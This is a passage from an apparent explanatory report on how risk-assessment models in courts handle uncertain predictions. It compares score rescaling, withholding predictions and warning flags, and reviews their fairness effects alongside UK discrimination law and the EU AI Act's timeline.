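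Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a score of 1 or −1 and everyone in group B a score of 2 or −2. Its confidence is 73% for group A and 88% for group B. If the developer halves group B's scores, the gap of 15 percentage points disappears. The ratio of group B's variance to group A's rises from 0.53 to 1, so the model passes the fairness rule that Kuzucu and colleagues proposed. But with a cut-off of 50%, everyone keeps the same label, so the error rates don't change. Any faults in the training data also remain.

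Halving the scores for group B lowers the model's average confidence from 88% to 73%. This fixes overconfidence if the model is correct for 73% of the group, but makes it underconfident by 15 points if it is correct for 88%. Average confidence is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to check calibration within each group.

Rescaling can still affect people when the court uses confidence for something else. If the court withholds predictions below 80% confidence, halving group B's scores stops judges from seeing any predictions for that group. If the cut-off for high risk is 80%, people whose probability falls from 88% to 73% lose the high-risk label.

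### Withholding uncertain predictions

When a model abstains, the judge decides without a prediction. Abstention usually raises the average accuracy of the predictions that remain. But Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups and even lower accuracy for the group that starts with the lowest accuracy.

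They explain this with the margin of a prediction. For a model with two possible answers, they measure confidence as half the size of the score, which gives 0 at a probability of 50% and 1 at 88%. The margin is this number with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A threshold of 1 removes every prediction with a margin between −1 and 1, leaving:

Accuracy = share with a margin of at least 1 / (share with a margin of at least 1 + share with a margin of −1 or less)

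Abstention raises a group's accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones. It works poorly for a group with many confident mistakes, because it doesn't remove them.

Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 but different averages:

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Share answered at a threshold of 1 | Accuracy of those answers |
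|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84.1% | 52% | 95.6% |
| B | 0.25 | 59.9% | 33% | 68.2% |
| C | −0.25 | 40.1% | 33% | 31.8% |

Accuracy rises for Groups A and B, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 points. Group C's accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including bell curves, a higher threshold raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50% or more and lowers it otherwise.

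Their experiments used five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, none of them about courts. They chose data in which models rely on misleading shortcuts. In the X-ray data, for example, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead and miss untreated patients.

On a language task, withholding half of all predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model withheld more predictions. Results for the worst groups in the other three datasets were mixed.

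Jones and colleagues also compared abstention with a hypothetical rule under which the same numbers of right and wrong predictions were kept, but selected at random regardless of group. Real abstention left the worst-performing group with lower accuracy than this rule did, so it favoured the groups that were already doing well.

The researchers found that group DRO was a partial remedy. Models trained this way had similar accuracy for every group before abstention, and abstention then improved accuracy for all of them. The method requires each person's group label during training.

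Later results on legal data suggest that this remedy is unreliable. When Santosh and Chowdhury used group DRO, the F1 gap narrowed in only four of ten comparisons, although the refinement gap narrowed in seven. The equal starting accuracy that makes abstention safer may therefore be hard to achieve with court cases.

In the recidivism study by Ni and colleagues, withholding uncertain predictions would have kept the predictions with the largest racial gaps, but in the one by Cooper and colleagues, it hardly changed the gap in false positive rates. The effect depends on the model and on which predictions the uncertainty measure removes, so a court should measure accuracy for each group at the threshold it plans to use.

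Abstention can also affect some groups more often than others. If a court withheld the most uncertain quarter of predictions in the study by Del Prete and colleagues, judges would have no score for about 29% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants.

Whether abstention harms the defendants depends on how accurate the judge is without the model. If the model is right in 55% of the withheld cases and the judge alone is right in 60%, abstention improves decisions. If those figures are reversed, abstention makes decisions worse, and more often for Black defendants.

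### Showing uncertain predictions with a warning

A court can instead show the judge every prediction and mark the uncertain ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "selective friction" and compares it with abstention. A yellow flag appears when a prediction's entropy reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 would flag every probability between about 32% and 68%, including Daniel's 65%.

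Sargeant and colleagues assume that the model is well calibrated for the population as a whole but perhaps not for each group. Poor calibration within a group can produce misleading flags. If the model gives some people in one group a 65% risk when their true risk is 80%, the judge will see a warning on predictions that should have been fairly certain.

The paper looks at what can happen when a judge sees a flagged prediction of reoffending. For simplicity, it assumes that high risk leads to a strict sentence and low risk to a light one.

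| Flagged prediction | Judge's decision | Judge and model | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Strict sentence | Agree | The judge relies too heavily on the model, perhaps under time pressure |
| Low risk | Strict sentence | Differ | The judge knows something the model does not, is prejudiced or distrusts uncertain predictions |
| Low risk | Light sentence | Agree | The judge has found supporting evidence, or has accepted the prediction without checking |
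| High risk | Light sentence | Differ | The judge knows about rehabilitation, family circumstances or the nature of the offence |

Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about judges who give a strict sentence despite a prediction of low risk. The defendant would have been better off if the judge had followed the model, and the flag may have given a prejudiced judge a reason to ignore the prediction. When a judge gives a light sentence despite a prediction of high risk, the flag may correct a mistake that the model made because it had too few similar cases.

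Sargeant and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. A small minority of decision-makers were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, but nobody has found a way to identify them in advance.

Flags can affect groups differently even when judges are impartial. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups are predicted to be low risk, and the model flags 20% of group A and 29% of group B. If judges give a strict sentence to one in ten flagged people, 20 people in group A and 29 in group B lose the benefit of a favourable prediction. Judges may also override flagged high-risk predictions, which would help group B more often, so the overall effect depends on how often they override in each direction.

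Sargeant and colleagues did not test flags on judges, but they call for research on whether flags lead judges to override predictions at different rates for different groups. They also recommend logging each prediction's entropy, whether it was flagged, whether the judge agreed and why. An auditor could use the log to compare override rates between groups, separately for high-risk and low-risk predictions.

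### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

US courts already have some experience with warnings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing if the score was not the sole basis for the decision and they exercised independent judgment. According to Sargeant and colleagues, the ruling requires five written warnings with every COMPAS report. One is that the tool is proprietary, so the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores. Another is that some studies have questioned whether the tool classifies a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.

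Sargeant and colleagues, drawing on a 2017 commentary in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubt that these warnings make judges meaningfully more sceptical. Judges have limited ability to evaluate a risk assessment tool, and a general warning does not make them better at it. There is also an anchoring effect, in which people's own estimates shift towards a number they have already seen.

The Loomis warnings are the same for every defendant, so a judge cannot use them to identify which scores are least certain. A judge who takes the warning about minority offenders seriously still has to guess how far to adjust a particular score. A yellow flag is specific to the individual prediction, which is an advantage if the uncertainty estimate is sound.

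Flags lose this advantage if they appear on almost every case. In the data from Catalonia, 39% of released prisoners returned to prison, an entropy of 0.965. With an entropy threshold of 0.9, a model that could barely tell which prisoners would return would flag nearly all of them. Sargeant and colleagues also note that a flag's effect depends on how common flags are.

### Discrimination and data protection law in the UK

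The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in public functions, such as policing and criminal justice, and in services to the public, such as lending. It distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues examined how both apply to abstention and flags.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. With narrow exceptions, the organisation cannot defend it as justified. Sargeant and colleagues think that neither abstention nor flags would usually count as direct discrimination, though they acknowledge that the question remains open. Courts have generally required a very close connection between the rule and the characteristic, such as that between pregnancy and being female. Entropy also depends on data quality, conflicting facts and how well the model fits, so its connection with race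 or sex is looser.

Indirect discrimination is more plausible. A rule that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. For abstention, the argument has three steps:

1. The rule is to withhold any prediction whose entropy reaches the threshold.
2. If the model is less certain about one group, its members go through a different and less consistent process more often. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this counts as a particular disadvantage.
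3. The organisation must then show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as avoiding wrong decisions based on uncertain predictions.

The second step is easier to establish for loans than for sentences, because a loan applicant may wait longer for a manual review. In criminal justice, judges normally decide without an algorithm, as Sargeant and colleagues recognise, so a defendant may find it harder to argue that not having a score is a disadvantage. The argument is stronger if evidence shows that unaided judges treat the defendant's group more harshly.

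For the third step, the organisation needs evidence that human decisions are better in uncertain cases, which the research on overrides does not clearly provide. It also has to consider less discriminatory alternatives. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting a separate threshold for each group or using flags. Separate thresholds and rescaling one group's scores carry their own legal risk, because both apply a different rule to people according to a protected characteristic.

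Flags are easier to justify because everyone goes through the same process and the judge still sees the prediction. They could nevertheless be unlawful in practice. If flags led judges to override favourable predictions more often for one group, the organisation would have to consider other measures, such as clearer explanations, training or a duty to record reasons.

Public bodies have a further duty to consider how their work affects equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not need proof that the software was biased. The duty starts when a public body buys a tool, and Sargeant and colleagues argue that a body is unlikely to meet it without asking the supplier about calibration within groups. An audit that compared only average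 confidence would not show whether the tool was calibrated within each group.

Data protection law creates a different incentive. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK law has generally allowed fully automated decisions, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by such decisions have safeguards, including the right to contest them, unless a human had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. An organisation could therefore show flagged predictions to an official who approves nearly all of them, and argue that the safeguards do not apply. Sargeant and colleagues consider it unsettled whether this argument would succeed, and suggest that the answer will probably depend on government guidance.

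### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of reoffending. Recital 61 of the Act gives bias, errors and opacity as reasons for including the court systems. The court category covers systems used by judicial authorities or on their behalf, and similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution, so it does not include a tool that predicts rulings only for a law firm's own use.

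The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but the exemption is narrow. According to guidance from the European Commission, a system that drafts decisions in small claims cases does not qualify, because it has too much influence on the decision. The Commission also explains that scoring a person's risk of human trafficking involves profiling, which rules out the exemption. The same reasoning would apply to a score that profiles people to predict reoffending.

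The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. The systems must also be appropriately accurate, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. The Act does not specifically require developers to compare confidence between groups.

These duties do not yet apply in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms the new dates and reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

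| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Has applied since 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data for bias checks, under strict conditions | Applies |
| Duty of developers and users to support their staff's understanding of AI | Applies, but does not require any particular level of knowledge |
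| Duties on data bias and accuracy for new high-risk systems in courts and law enforcement | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems already in use by public authorities, if their design does not change significantly | Public authorities and developers have until 2 August 2030 |

If RisCanvi counts as a high-risk AI system, for example, its developer and the Catalan prisons have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A significant change to its design after 2 December 2027 would make the duties apply sooner.

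Comparing groups by ethnicity requires data that EU law specially protects. The European Union now lets developers and users of AI systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, use safeguards such as pseudonyms, record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that the strict necessity limit be kept, according to the National Law Review.

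Independent audits could be harder because one condition of this permission bars the organisation from transferring the sensitive data to other parties or letting them access it. An outside auditor may therefore have to write the comparison code and ask the organisation to run it and return only the totals for each group. Data on sex and age are not in the specially protected categories, so comparisons between men and women or between age groups do not need this permission, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.
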